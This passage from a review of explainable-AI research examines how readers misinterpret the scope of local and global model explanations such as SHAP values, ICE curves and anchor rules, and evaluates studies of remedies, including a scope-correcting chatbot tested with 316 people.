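Jacovi and colleagues start from what the explanation omits. Drawing on research into how people make sense of behavior, they divide a full causal story into four parts and illustrate them with a self-driving car that hits a wall. The car's software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and this misreading is the internal representation. Dirt on the camera led to the misreading, so it is a cause of the representation. A bump that threw the car off the road is an external cause, since it affected the outcome but not what the software had registered. The fourth part is a contrast case, such as the car reading the sign correctly with a clean camera.

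A feature attribution gives only some of these parts. In one of the paper's examples, a model classifies the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". The explanation doesn't show whether the model treated the word as a nationality or a type of food, or which replacement would have changed the result. A reader may assume one answer without noticing and then wrongly predict the result for a review of the best Indian food or the best fish.

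Jacovi and colleagues also suggest that people often fill such gaps by imagining how they would have acted in the machine's place. A human lender who dislikes long loans would probably dislike them for most customers, so a reader who thinks of the model as a lender may expect it to count long loans against most customers too. This would fit the nine participants' belief that Alex's curves held for everyone, although the interviews didn't test where that belief came from.

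Xuan and colleagues trace misreadings to a mismatch between what an explanation leaves out and what the reader knows. They call a simplified explanation leaky if people can read it correctly only when they know the omitted details. The term comes from software development, where a leaky abstraction is a simplified layer that programmers can't use properly without knowing how the underlying system works.

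An explanation is leaky in this sense only for certain questions. A reader can see from an ICE curve that Alex's score would rise with his payment rate without knowing how the curve is made. But to see that the curve can't rank the features, the reader has to know that it comes from varying one feature while holding the others fixed, and that this measures the effect of changing the feature, not the feature's contribution to the present score. People who don't know this make an assumption of their own.

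Leakiness therefore differs from limited scope, which every explanation has and which does no harm until someone asks a question beyond it. It also isn't a cognitive bias, although biases may influence which assumption a person chooses. Leakiness describes the participants' reasoning well but predicts little about its details. For example, it doesn't explain why only four of the nine misread the SHAP values for direction while all nine misread the ICE curves for importance.

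Classifications of failures by origin have the same overlap. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes failures of the system from failures specific to the user. System failures include inaccurate explanations and explanations that contradict each other. User failures include explanations of a kind the person didn't need, explanations that conflict with what an expert already knows, and biased inferences. The paper counts the illusion of explanatory depth among the biased inferences.

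Confusing local and global explanations could fall under several of these headings. An applicant who wants to know the bank's general policy but receives a chart of her own case has the wrong kind of explanation. If she generalizes from it, she makes a biased inference. If she later sees a global ranking that differs from her chart, as one participant did, the two will seem to contradict each other even though both are accurate. Bove and colleagues accept that some failures occur because components that each work properly fit together poorly, and warn that repairing one component may then be the wrong response.

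### What would help, according to each account

If the illusion of explanatory depth is the main cause, people should have to test their understanding before they rely on it, for instance by predicting a few new cases. This would probably make them less confident. But Meyers and colleagues' results suggest that the doubt could spread to things they had understood correctly, and it wouldn't show them which inference was wrong.

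If people overgeneralize because they are looking for patterns, they need to see exceptions. The participant in Chromik and colleagues' study who had a rule about credit history began to doubt it after finding a borrower who didn't fit. But in Williams and colleagues' second experiment, people who explained were still making more mistakes on the exceptions after repeated correction.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend giving readers the whole causal story and letting them test their ideas by asking about other cases. The dashboard supplied much of the missing information about Alex, but misreadings persisted. It didn't fully test the proposal, though, because participants had to connect three separate charts into a story themselves.

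The idea of leaky explanations implies that people need the hidden detail when it matters. Someone who tries to rank features by their ICE curves should first hear why the curves can't show that ranking, and then see an explanation that can. Neither the dashboard nor the first chatbot did this. Both failed, as this account would predict, but their failure doesn't confirm that the missing step would work. Xuan and colleagues went on to test that with 316 people.

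Nine interviews can refute the claim that people always correct themselves once the right information is in front of them, because that takes only a few clear counterexamples, but they can't establish how common any misreading is. The participants had answered flyers on social media. Even in a random sample, a result of nine out of nine would occur about one time in twenty if only 72% of people read ICE curves that way. The result for counterfactuals was seven out of nine, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

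The interviews also suggest that the mistake depends on both the reader and the explanation. The same nine people ranked features correctly from SHAP values and incorrectly from ICE curves, so the mistake can't be a fixed trait of the reader. But only some of them misread the SHAP values when judging direction, so the explanation alone doesn't determine the mistake. The wording of the questions may have contributed too, because "Which three features had the biggest impact" implies that there is an answer, and a cooperative person will try to find it.

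A comparison with people who know exactly how ICE curves work would help to separate the accounts. General experience with data wouldn't be enough, since Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists widely misused such tools. If hidden details are the problem, people who know those details should recognize what the curves can't show. If the illusion of explanatory depth is the problem, there is less reason to expect this, because researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

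## Showing local and global explanations together

If readers misread an explanation's scope because they have only one kind of explanation, an obvious remedy is to show them both. The earlier loan model example suggests that adding one kind should work better than adding the other.

The bank employee is writing to an applicant with a long home loan and a missed payment. The global ranking puts missed payments last, but the applicant's own SHAP values would show the employee that it was the missed payment that lowered her score. The applicant with a clean record, who wants to advise a friend, gains much less from seeing the ranking, since two different loan formulas gave her the same bars and the same ranking. ICE curves for many applicants would at least show her that a longer term might affect her friend differently, because half of the curves would rise with a longer term and half would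 fall.

A direct test of the remedy would compare people who have one kind of explanation with people who have both. Those with only local explanations would predict the model's results in other cases, those with only a global explanation would name the reasons for a single result, and everyone could answer that they can't tell. None of the experiments below runs this test. They mostly measure how well people predict a model, how good people's own decisions are, or which explanation they like.

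Results conflict even on the simpler question of whether global explanations help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies. In one of them, model cards (short descriptions of a model's training data, known biases and intended use) raised trust and made people less likely to accept recommendations blindly. In two others, adding model cards and feature importance had no effect.

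### Predicting what a model will do

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest gain from combining local and global explanations. In the study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners predicted whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. The explanations used concepts that people recognize, such as "striped" or "horse shape", instead of pixels. The global explanation showed how much each of six concepts contributed to the label "zebra" across many pictures, and the local one gave scores for the same concepts in a single picture. All participants also received basic facts about the classifier, including its accuracy and three sample predictions.

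People predicted 69% of the labels correctly without an explanation, 65% with the global explanation, and 82% with both local and global explanations. The gain from showing both was large on pictures the classifier got right (from 66% to 84%) but small and not significant on those it got wrong (from 68% to 74%).

The study had no group with only local explanations, so the gain may have come entirely from the local scores. The global explanation alone brought no improvement and may have done slight harm. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was "inherently local" and that many of the pictures were borderline cases, which gave a global explanation little chance to help.

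A bigger problem with using the study as evidence about over-interpretation is that participants saw the local scores for the same picture whose label they had to predict. A score estimates how much a concept changed the predicted probability of "zebra", so it reveals part of the answer. For a picture of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the scores were zero, and the classifier did not label it a zebra. Some participants noticed this and wondered whether zero scores reliably indicated a negative prediction. Reading a local explanation of the case at hand is easier than generalizing from other cases, which participants had to do in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment because they saw saliency maps only for other photographs.

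Some people who saw both explanations combined them, giving a local score more weight if the concept was important globally. A positive score for "animal" therefore counted for more than a negative one for "color". Schrouff and colleagues take this as a sign that the combination was useful. But a local score already measures the concept's effect on that picture, and weighting it by the global score lets typical zebra pictures influence how people judge this one. These people had the right local information but still made a mild global-to-local over-interpretation.

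Radensky, Downey and colleagues, in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021), did include people with only local explanations. They ran two studies, each with 30 computer science researchers, on a system that recommends research papers. The global explanation listed the terms with the largest weights in the model, and the local one listed the two to four terms that counted most for a particular paper. In the first study, 15 people tried each kind in turn and the other 15 had both at once.

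Participants in the first study spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed of papers on a topic of their own, then rated statements from 1 to 7. People with both kinds of explanation felt better able to explain how the system should change than people with only the global one (p = 0.015) or only local ones (p = 0.030). Neither difference remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the researchers didn't check how well participants could explain the changes.

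The second study came closer to testing scope. Participants ranked three new papers as they thought the system would. One feed was supposed to cover misinformation on social media, but the model favored papers about the coronavirus, so it would rank a relevant paper last if it was about something else. A global explanation could reveal this bias directly, whereas people with only local explanations had to infer it by comparing several papers. The three conditions (local, global or both) did not differ significantly in how often people correctly predicted which paper the system would rank last. On the misinformation feed, people with both explanations took longer than people with only the global one, but this comparison was not planned. In a follow-up with time limits, no condition had a clear advantage.

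This result is weak evidence on whether showing both kinds of explanation prevents over-interpretation. The study had a small sample and scored each ranking only as right or wrong. The recommender was also a linear model, so generalizing from local explanations was mostly sound, which left few errors for a global explanation to prevent.

The two studies show that people who have both kinds of explanation may not use both. In the second study, people with only local explanations opened 9.3 of them on average, while people who also had the global one opened 2.7. Part of the difference may come from the interface, since only the group with only local explanations could open them all with one click. In the first study, 9 of the 30 participants mentioned forgetting the local explanations or rarely using them, and one said the same of the global explanation.

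Other reports that combining the two helps are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Radensky and colleagues cite an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which people with both kinds of explanation were best at evaluating reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error. But *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the saliency maps used as local explanations in that experiment as lacking, and replaces them with another local method.

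### One rule or all the rules

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) asked people how well an explanation allowed them to generalize. They analyzed the answers of 49 crowd workers, who each read several explanations of decision trees that predict coronary heart disease. A local explanation gave the one rule that had classified a patient as high-risk. A "global" explanation listed every rule that leads to a high-risk classification and then named the one this patient followed, so the study compares local explanations with a combination of local and global ones.

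Participants rated their agreement that they understood how the model would behave for another patient, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The average was 0.71 with one rule and 0.72 with all the rules for the smaller trees, and 0.67 and 0.74 for the larger trees. The overall difference was not significant. A single rule covers only the patients who meet its conditions, yet people felt about as able to predict the model's behavior for another patient from one rule as from the full list.

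Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people are too confident in generalizing from a local explanation. It doesn't establish that the participants were wrong, because they never had to predict a result for another patient. They may also have relied on what they already knew about smoking and heart disease.

The researchers did score one task, in which participants ticked the features they considered important after reading each explanation. The longer, global explanations appeared to make people worse at it. With local explanations, the average error was 0.07 for the smaller tree and 0.13 for the larger one, compared with 0.19 and 0.30 with global explanations. However, the correct answers depended on the type of explanation. They were the features in the patient's own rule after a local explanation, but all the features in the tree after a global one.

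In the paper's example, the model puts a patient, Mr. Bender, at high risk because of his weight and how much alcohol he drinks, even though he isn't a heavy smoker and his total cholesterol isn't high. His level of HDL, one type of cholesterol, played no part, because the tree checks it only for patients with a healthy weight. Someone who left HDL out would be marked right after seeing the local explanation but wrong after seeing the global one. The scoring penalizes people for keeping Mr. Bender's case separate from the whole model, though a test of global-to-local over-interpretation should reward them for it.

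Sivaprasad and colleagues also sorted the 49 participants into three groups by their ratings and scores. Thirty-eight were in groups that rated the global explanations highest, although participants found these explanations wordier and made more errors with them. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to their understanding, even allowing for the flaw in the scoring.

### Deciding about loans and jobs

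In real use, people often have to decide about an applicant rather than predict what a model will do. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalyzed data from 242 people in two such experiments, one on loans and one on hiring. Participants saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence, and either a local explanation or what the paper calls a "model-centric" one, which summarizes how the model generally behaves.

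When the AI was right, local explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 46%, and high confidence nearly tripled them. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the explanation's effect depended on the participant's need for cognition, meaning how much they tend to seek out and enjoy demanding thinking.

| Need for cognition | Followed the wrong recommendation, model-centric explanation | Followed it, local explanation |
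|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 11% |
| High | 17% | 24% |

Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engage more with the details of a local explanation and use them to rationalize the AI's mistake. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from only 133 decisions and the interaction was barely significant (p = 0.041). The percentages also follow the same pattern as the paper's own regression but are far lower. For the hiring task, the regression coefficients imply rates of about 81% and 62% for people with a low need for cognition, and 67% and 80% for those with a high one.

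The reanalysis's labels are also a problem, because the explanation it counts as model-centric explains only one prediction. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes the original loan experiment, which had 288 participants. Those in the "model-centric" group saw an Anchor rule for the current application. This is an if-then rule chosen so that, when its conditions hold, the model makes the same prediction at least 95% of the time. The loan data therefore compare two kinds of local explanation. The Anchor rule was shown with its coverage, the share of cases in the dataset that it applies to, and SHAP values have no such measure.

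Cau and Spano (2025) describe the original hiring experiment in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Participants could request four types of explanation: a local one, a combined local and global one, statistics about the training data, and a hybrid. None of these was a purely global explanation, so the reanalysis may have compared the local explanation with the combined one. The original analysis found no significant differences among the four types in accuracy or in how often people followed wrong recommendations.

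Neither experiment measured whether people misread the scope of an explanation. Someone could wrongly believe that the model favors long loans for everybody and still make the right decision about the applicant on the screen. It's also possible to understand exactly what the explanation covers and still accept a wrong prediction, because an explanation can accurately describe how the model reached it.

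### Choosing a second explanation to fill a gap

A second explanation is more likely to help if it addresses the mistake readers tend to make with the first. Xuan and colleagues (2025) call this a complementary explanation and propose a way to choose one. A designer lists what information the first explanation gives and what it leaves open, identifies what readers are likely to infer wrongly, and looks for an explanation that gives them the correct information.

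Xuan and colleagues use four criteria to choose which explanations to pair. Novelty means the second explanation adds information, as when a chart of the whole population shows whether one patient's values are unusual. Granularity means it can offer a broader or more detailed view. Non-redundancy excludes pairs that largely repeat each other, such as decision rules and counterfactuals, which both show the feature values that determine an outcome. Coherency means the two explanations have enough in common for readers to connect them.

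Their main example is a patient with a high predicted risk of heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, so the patient may think that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that a small reduction in blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. By itself, the counterfactual could suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the attribution shows that cholesterol contributed more.

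Both explanations are about the same patient, though, so the example deals with content errors. After seeing both, the patient could still conclude that cholesterol is the biggest factor for everyone.

The paper also defines three measures. Information richness, *H*(*X*), is the amount of intelligible information in explanation *X*, and it grows more slowly as the explanation gets longer and harder to process. Mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the information that explanations *X* and *Y* share. Information gain is what *Y* adds for someone who already has *X*:

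$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

If the counterfactual had a richness of 10 and shared 4 with the attribution, for example, its information gain would be 6. But these numbers are invented, because the paper gives no procedure for computing any of the measures. It mentions factors in richness, such as the number of features and the length of the explanation, but doesn't say how to combine them. The symbols come from information theory, where *H* is calculated from probabilities, but the framework doesn't specify any probabilities. It writes mutual information as *H*(*X*) ∩ *H*(*Y*), the overlap of two circles in a diagram, which has no arithmetic meaning if *H*(*X*) and *H*(*Y*) are numbers.

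A designer couldn't choose a pair by highest gain alone, because for a given *Y*, the gain is highest when the two explanations don't overlap. Xuan and colleagues reject such pairs as incoherent. They want a small overlap but don't say how small.

This matters for combining local and global explanations because their example of an incoherent pair is a counterfactual shown with a ranking of global feature importance. The counterfactual describes changes to one case and the ranking describes features overall, so readers may be unable to connect them. One applicant's SHAP values and a global ranking based on SHAP values have more in common, since both show how much features contribute. That pair would help the bank employee but not the applicant's friend.

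The paper left user tests to future work. The later dashboard interviews included the recommended pair of SHAP values and a counterfactual, but participants still misread the explanations. This is one reason to consider correcting readers in conversation as well.

### Placing one case among the others

An interface can show where one case falls within the model's overall behavior instead of putting separate explanations side by side. Chromik, who also led the study of SHAP values and loan requests, built such an interface, SHAPRap. *Making SHAP Rap* describes a table of loan requests in which red and green shading shows each feature's SHAP value. Next to the table, box plots show the SHAP values that each feature value received across the dataset. Each box contains the middle half of these values, so a narrow box means the feature value has a consistent effect, and a wide one means its effect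 depends on other features.

If a contribution is outside the box by more than one and a half times the box's width, an orange circle warns the user not to generalize from it. Pointing at the circle highlights anything else unusual about the same request, as a hint about which features interact. Short texts explain the elements of the display.

In the loan model, this display would avoid several of the errors described earlier. The box for a missed payment would be a single line at −57, so the employee couldn't overlook how much it matters when it occurs. The box for a long term would stretch from −10 to +10. The applicant with a bar of +10 could see that a long term counts against many other people, but not that this depends on the purpose of their loans. She would get no orange circle, because the circles warn only of rare exceptions, and a long term helps half of all applicants and hurts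 the other half.

The auditor in the gender example needed to find rare exceptions. For gender, 92% of women have a SHAP value of −0.6 and the 8% who want a business loan have −8.1, so SHAPRap would flag all of that 8%. But the hint about interactions would fail. Among business loans, the SHAP value for loan type is −20.7 for women and −6.9 for men, and with equal numbers of each, both values fall within the box. The auditor would see that gender matters a lot for some women but would have to work out the role of loan type without help.

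Chromik tested the interface with 16 people, all with at least a graduate degree. Only six knew how to read a box plot. They explored SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes, rated their understanding, and then predicted the model's output for six loan requests using the global view. Eleven said they understood at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of those eleven beat the average score expected from random guessing. Six of the 16 participants scored below that average. One wrote that they understood the boxes but "found it hard to actually apply this data to the applicants".

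The test had no group that saw only the shaded table or only the box plots, so it can't show what linking them contributed. It also barely tested the orange circles, because Chromik wanted to find out whether people had understood the model's typical behavior and so chose requests with at most two unusual contributions.

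## Stating the scope and correcting the reader

Stating beside each local explanation that it covers only that case is a simpler remedy than a new interface. In their 2025 paper, Xuan and colleagues give an example for a model that predicts diabetes, in which the doctor reads that the explanation "applies exclusively to this patient" and doesn't mean glucose is the most important factor in every case. A bank could do the same with an applicant's SHAP values, and could note beside its global ranking that the order may not fit a particular applicant.

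Xuan and colleagues doubt that this is enough. An explanation leaves out so much that a full list of its limits would be impractical to write and tiring to read. The loan applicant's chart doesn't show how a long term affects other people, what a shorter term would do to her own score, or whether the term's effect depends on the purpose of the loan. Readers would also have to understand each limit and remember it when they draw a conclusion. An applicant could accept that her chart is about her alone and still advise a friend to choose the same term, because the friend seems to be in her position. A warning also doesn't give her the information she was looking for, which Xuan and colleagues think could reduce her trust and interest in the system.

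A scope statement can still correct the most common mistake in one sentence, even if a full list would be too long. But apparently nobody has tested a printed scope statement by itself, and research on related warnings is only modestly encouraging. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI that classifies skin lesions. One introduction disclosed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the model's prediction a lot. Only this disclosure reliably affected how closely people's trust matched the system's performance, and only in their ratings of single predictions. The cases people saw accounted for much more of the variation than the introduction they read.

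*The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of 52 mostly young and highly educated people, describes general AI disclaimers as ineffective, although it didn't check whether anyone had read them. It recommends comparing fixed disclaimers with warnings about specific claims.

### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot in 2026 that gives a warning only when a reader's question calls for one. They call it the Explanation Navigator. It extends the chatbot from their nine interviews, which supplied extra explanations but didn't tell people why the one in front of them couldn't answer their question. The new version handles each question in up to four steps:

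1. It identifies what the user wants to know, such as which feature matters most or whether a pattern holds for other applicants.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If not, it tells the user so and gives the reason.
4. It then shows an explanation that can answer the question, and says why that one is suitable.

When the explanation on the screen is sufficient, the chatbot simply uses it to answer.

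Suppose a user looking at an applicant's ICE curves asks which feature matters most. The chatbot explains why the curves can't be used to rank the features, then shows the SHAP values. The curves stay on the screen, so the user can compare the two.

The researchers wrote an entry on each explanation method so that the chatbot's language model, GPT-5.1, doesn't have to infer what each explanation can support. Each entry covers the method's purpose, how it works and which conclusions it can't support, including the misreadings from the interviews. This partly answers the objection about long lists, because an entry can cover many limits while the user reads only the one that matters for their question.

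Correct routing depends on interpreting the question correctly. In a sample of 100 questions from the later experiment, the language model chose a suitable tool for 83. Some questions are ambiguous about scope. "What is the most important factor?" could refer to one applicant or to all of them. In the entry for SHAP values, the researchers instruct the language model to assume the first meaning when users are discussing their own profile. That will usually be right, but a user who wanted to know the bank's general policy would get a chart for one applicant.

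Choosing the second explanation can be difficult too. If the applicant with a bar of +10 asks whether a long term would also help her friend, she can't find out from the global ranking. She needs the model's predictions for her friend's application with a long term and with a short one. The Navigator has a function that recalculates a prediction after a change, but the language model would have to identify it as the right one for this question.

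### The basis in refutation texts

Xuan and colleagues based the order of the steps on research into refutation texts, which teachers and science writers use to correct misconceptions. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) describe three typical components in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*: a common mistaken belief, an explicit statement of what is wrong with it, and the correct information, often with an explanation.

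According to one theory of why this works, old beliefs stay in memory after people learn something new. Reading the mistake and the correction close together activates both at once, and the correct belief can then prevail. A text that gives only the correct information may not remind readers of the mistake, so they don't notice a conflict. This would explain why people in the interviews kept ranking features by their ICE curves when the SHAP values were on the same screen.

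Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Readers of refutation texts ended up with more accurate beliefs than readers of other texts, by 0.37 standard deviations on average. That difference would put the average reader of a refutation text ahead of about 64% of the comparison group. But the 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new study runs from −0.53 to 1.26, so a particular text could have no effect or do harm. The researchers examined 26 characteristics of the texts, readers and studies, and none explained the variation.

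Most of this research is about beliefs on scientific topics, such as vaccines or the seasons, which people may have held for years. A belief about a chart may have just formed and be easier to change. But the writer of a refutation text brings up the mistake, whereas the Navigator responds only when the user asks, and a bank employee who is sure that the top-ranked feature explains a refusal has no reason to ask.

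A designer could write a printed scope statement as a refutation text. It might say that many people think the longest bar shows the factor that matters most for everyone, that this is wrong because the bars describe one application, and that a second chart covers applicants in general. This would reach people who don't ask questions, but it would correct only the mistakes the designer expected.

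### The experiment with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online, using the credit model from their interviews. They randomly assigned participants to one of six groups of 51 to 54 people. Three groups saw SHAP values and three saw ICE curves. For each type of explanation, a baseline group received only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. A second group, in the "scope disclosure" condition, could also question a limited chatbot that explained why an inference was unsupported but didn't offer a second explanation. The third group used the full Navigator.

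Participants first studied explanations for two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot on two new applicants. For each applicant, they answered the four questions from the interviews and one about the model in general. The general question for SHAP values was whether a certain feature was the most important for all applicants, and the one for ICE curves was whether increasing a feature would raise other applicants' scores. Every question had the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten.

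| Correct answers | Baseline | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, questions the explanation answers | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP values, questions it can't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, questions the explanation can't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On questions that the explanation couldn't answer, the scope disclosure group did significantly better than the baseline group, and the full Navigator group did significantly better than the scope disclosure group. The baseline group, which had SHAP values, did about as well as chance (28%).

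The gains can't come only from people choosing "cannot tell" more often, because that would have lowered their scores on the questions the explanation did answer. For SHAP values, those scores rose about 12 points with either chatbot. For ICE curves, the full Navigator raised them 13.4 points over the baseline. The full Navigator did not differ significantly from scope disclosure on these questions for either type of explanation.

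The paper's overall scores for SHAP values, 49.3% for the baseline and 76.0% for the Navigator, don't match its separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. With four answerable questions and six unanswerable ones, the overall scores should be about 44% and 72%. The gain is about 27 points either way.

People found the full Navigator more useful than the limited chatbot. Those who had SHAP values with scope disclosure rated the explanation as less detailed than the baseline group did, although both groups saw the same explanation. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the disclosure made people more aware of what the explanation left out. This drop didn't occur with the full Navigator or with ICE curves.

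### What the experiment leaves open

Only two of the six unanswerable questions, one per applicant, tested whether people took a local explanation as global. The other four tested content errors, such as using SHAP values to decide what to change. Xuan and colleagues don't report results for the two local-to-global questions separately. With SHAP values, people who had used the full Navigator got about 2.2 more of the six right than the baseline group, but the four content questions could account for the whole difference. The experiment shows that conversation can reduce unsupported inferences, but not how much it reduces local-to-global over-interpretation.

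The comparison with the baseline also favored the chatbots, because people in the chatbot groups read a page of instructions that the baseline group never saw. The instructions were to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and one sample question was whether the explanation covered only this applicant or also patterns across many others. This nearly gave away the answer to the general questions. The chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the baseline group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instructions and the extra time. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since both groups read the same page and spent similar amounts of time.

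That comparison shows that adding a second explanation helps, but not whether people who get one still need the warning. Testing this would require a group that received a suitable second explanation without a warning. Xuan and colleagues left that group out because the earlier chatbot, which worked this way, had not reliably corrected people in the interviews, but this is a weak reason because there were only nine interviews.

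After using the full Navigator, people still got 34% of the unanswerable questions wrong with SHAP values and 39% with ICE curves. The test came right after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. The researchers also required people to ask questions, so it is unclear how many would have asked any on their own.

The study covered two kinds of local explanation and one credit scenario, and 71% of participants reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. It did not ask them to interpret global explanations. In principle, the same steps could help the bank employee. If the employee asked whether the loan's term was a main reason for a refusal, the chatbot would reply that the ranking averages over all applicants, and then show this applicant's SHAP values. But nobody has tested this kind of correction on people who take global explanations as local.

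### General claims with numbers attached

Stopping people from generalizing may also be the wrong goal. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, argue that people usually study a local explanation to learn something general, such as whether a model relies on a spurious pattern or discriminates against a group, rather than to learn about one input. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, explaining made people look for patterns, which suggests that this wish to generalize is hard to suppress.

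Zhou and colleagues compare the problem with measuring accuracy. Nobody would conclude from one correct prediction that a model is usually right, because there are statistics for that. They propose similar statistics for general claims about explanations. A claim takes the form of a rule, which specifies the features it applies to and the range in which their attributions should fall. If *U* is a feature drawn at random from a random case, *a*(*U*) is 1 when the rule applies to it, *b*(*U*) is the range, and *e*(*U*) is the actual attribution, then

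$$\text{coverage}=P\bigl(a(U)=1\bigr)\qquad \text{validity}=P\bigl(e(U)\in b(U)\mid a(U)=1\bigr)$$

Coverage is the share of the data the rule applies to, and validity is how often the rule is right when it applies. A rule can always become more valid by predicting a wider range, so a third measure, sharpness, rewards narrow ranges. Sharpness is one minus the share of all attributions in the data that fall within the predicted range, leaving out any equal to the actual value.

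Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive, and the word "memorable" has a SHAP value of 0.48. A reader who infers that even more positive words, such as "flawless", contribute at least as much would be right only 3.1% of the time, and the rule covers just 1.6% of words. To be right 90% of the time, the rule would have to allow any value from −0.01 to 1, which is little more than saying that such words seldom count against a positive review. A reader who assumes that words such as "the" and "of" hardly matter, with SHAP values between −0.05 and 0.05, would be right for only 64% of them.

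The researchers also simulated how people might draw rules from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. Rules from one explanation had low validity and varied greatly with the choice of example. Even with ten, only one of the methods they tried reached validity above 80%, and only for common words like "the". Rules that started from a belief about how the model should work generally did badly. The simulation used formulas in place of readers, so it shows how unreliable such generalizations can be but doesn't measure how often people make them.

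Careful work produced better rules, but they were still imprecise. Nine rules written with the help of 300 sentences covered every word in new sentences and were right 89.4% of the time, but their ranges were so wide that a random attribution would have fallen within them about 74% of the time. Writing one such set took about three hours. Zhou and colleagues see an advantage in knowing how imprecise one's understanding is, but an applicant with one chart can't write and test such rules, so the bank would have to do it and publish the figures.

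### Rules that show where they apply

Anchor rules, which appeared in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, attach similar measures to a single local explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed them in *Anchors* because readers can't tell which other cases a LIME explanation applies to. LIME might show that "not" counted in favor of a positive prediction for "This movie is not bad", and a reader could wrongly expect the same in "This movie is not very good". The anchor rule for the first sentence is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts a positive review, so the rule doesn't apply to the second sentence, which lacks "bad".

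An anchor *A* for a case *x* is a set of conditions that *x* meets. Its two measures are

$$\text{precision}=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)=1\bigr)\qquad \text{coverage}=P\bigl(A(z)=1\bigr)$$

where *f* is the model, *z* is a randomly altered version of the case, and *A*(*z*) is 1 if *z* meets the conditions. For tabular data, the altered versions come from real rows in a dataset, so coverage is roughly the share of people to whom the rule applies. The algorithm adds conditions until it is confident that the precision is at least 95%, and prefers rules with more coverage.

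Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's output for new cases, before and after seeing explanations of other cases, and could answer "I don't know". This design comes close to directly testing whether people over-apply local explanations to new cases. In two tasks, the model used data about people to predict either income or re-arrest after prison. In the other two, it answered questions about a picture. Each cell below gives the share of cases for which the students made a prediction, followed by the share of those predictions that were right.

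| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80%, 55% right | 89%, 68% right | 43%, 100% right |
| Re-arrest | 64%, 83% right | 55%, 98% right | 25%, 98% right |
| First picture | 40%, 62% right | 72%, 58% right | 32%, 93% right |
| Second picture | 31%, 68% right | 54%, 76% right | 27%, 99% right |

The students with anchors made far fewer predictions and were nearly always right. On the first picture, LIME made students more willing to predict but no more accurate, as one would expect if they applied the explanation to cases it didn't fit.

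Students with anchors were more precise but made fewer predictions, though. On the income task, students with LIME predicted 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while those with an anchor predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. Anchors are better if a wrong belief is worse than no belief. The gap in precision also varied. On the re-arrest task, LIME did as well as anchors after one explanation, then fell to 73% after a second, while anchors stayed at 96%. On the income task, the two were about equal after a second explanation. With so few students, such differences may partly reflect who was in which group.

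An anchor can also be too specific to be useful. For one person near the boundary between two income predictions, the rule needed nine conditions, including age, marital status and occupation, so it applied to hardly anyone else.

### A rule about long loans

We can try both approaches on the loan model. Someone who sees the chart for a long car loan might form the rule "a long term lowers the score". If this means that changing from a short term to a long one lowers any applicant's score, the rule is right for half of all applicants. Limited to car loans, it covers only that half and is always right. The words "for car loans" state the scope more informatively than "for this applicant only", because the friend can tell from them whether the rule applies to him.

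Zhou and colleagues' measures concern attributions, not the effects of changes, so the figures differ. The rule "a long term has a negative SHAP value" applies to the half of applicants who have a long term and is valid for half of those. Adding "on a car loan" reduces the coverage to a quarter of applicants but raises the validity to 100%, with a sharpness of 98%. Changing the original rule to predict a SHAP value between −10 and +10 would also make it fully valid, but its sharpness would be 35% and it wouldn't specify the sign.

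An applicant with a long car loan and a clean record scores 60. A suitable anchor for this score is "if the term is long and the loan is for a car, the score is 60". Its precision is 95%, since only the applicants with a missed payment score differently, and its coverage is 25%. An anchor with only the term would have a precision of 47.5%. The full anchor shows that a long term and a car loan together almost always give this score, but not what a short term would do. If the bank lends to everyone above 50, the anchor for its decision would be "if there is no missed payment, approve", which has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 95% and doesn't include the term.

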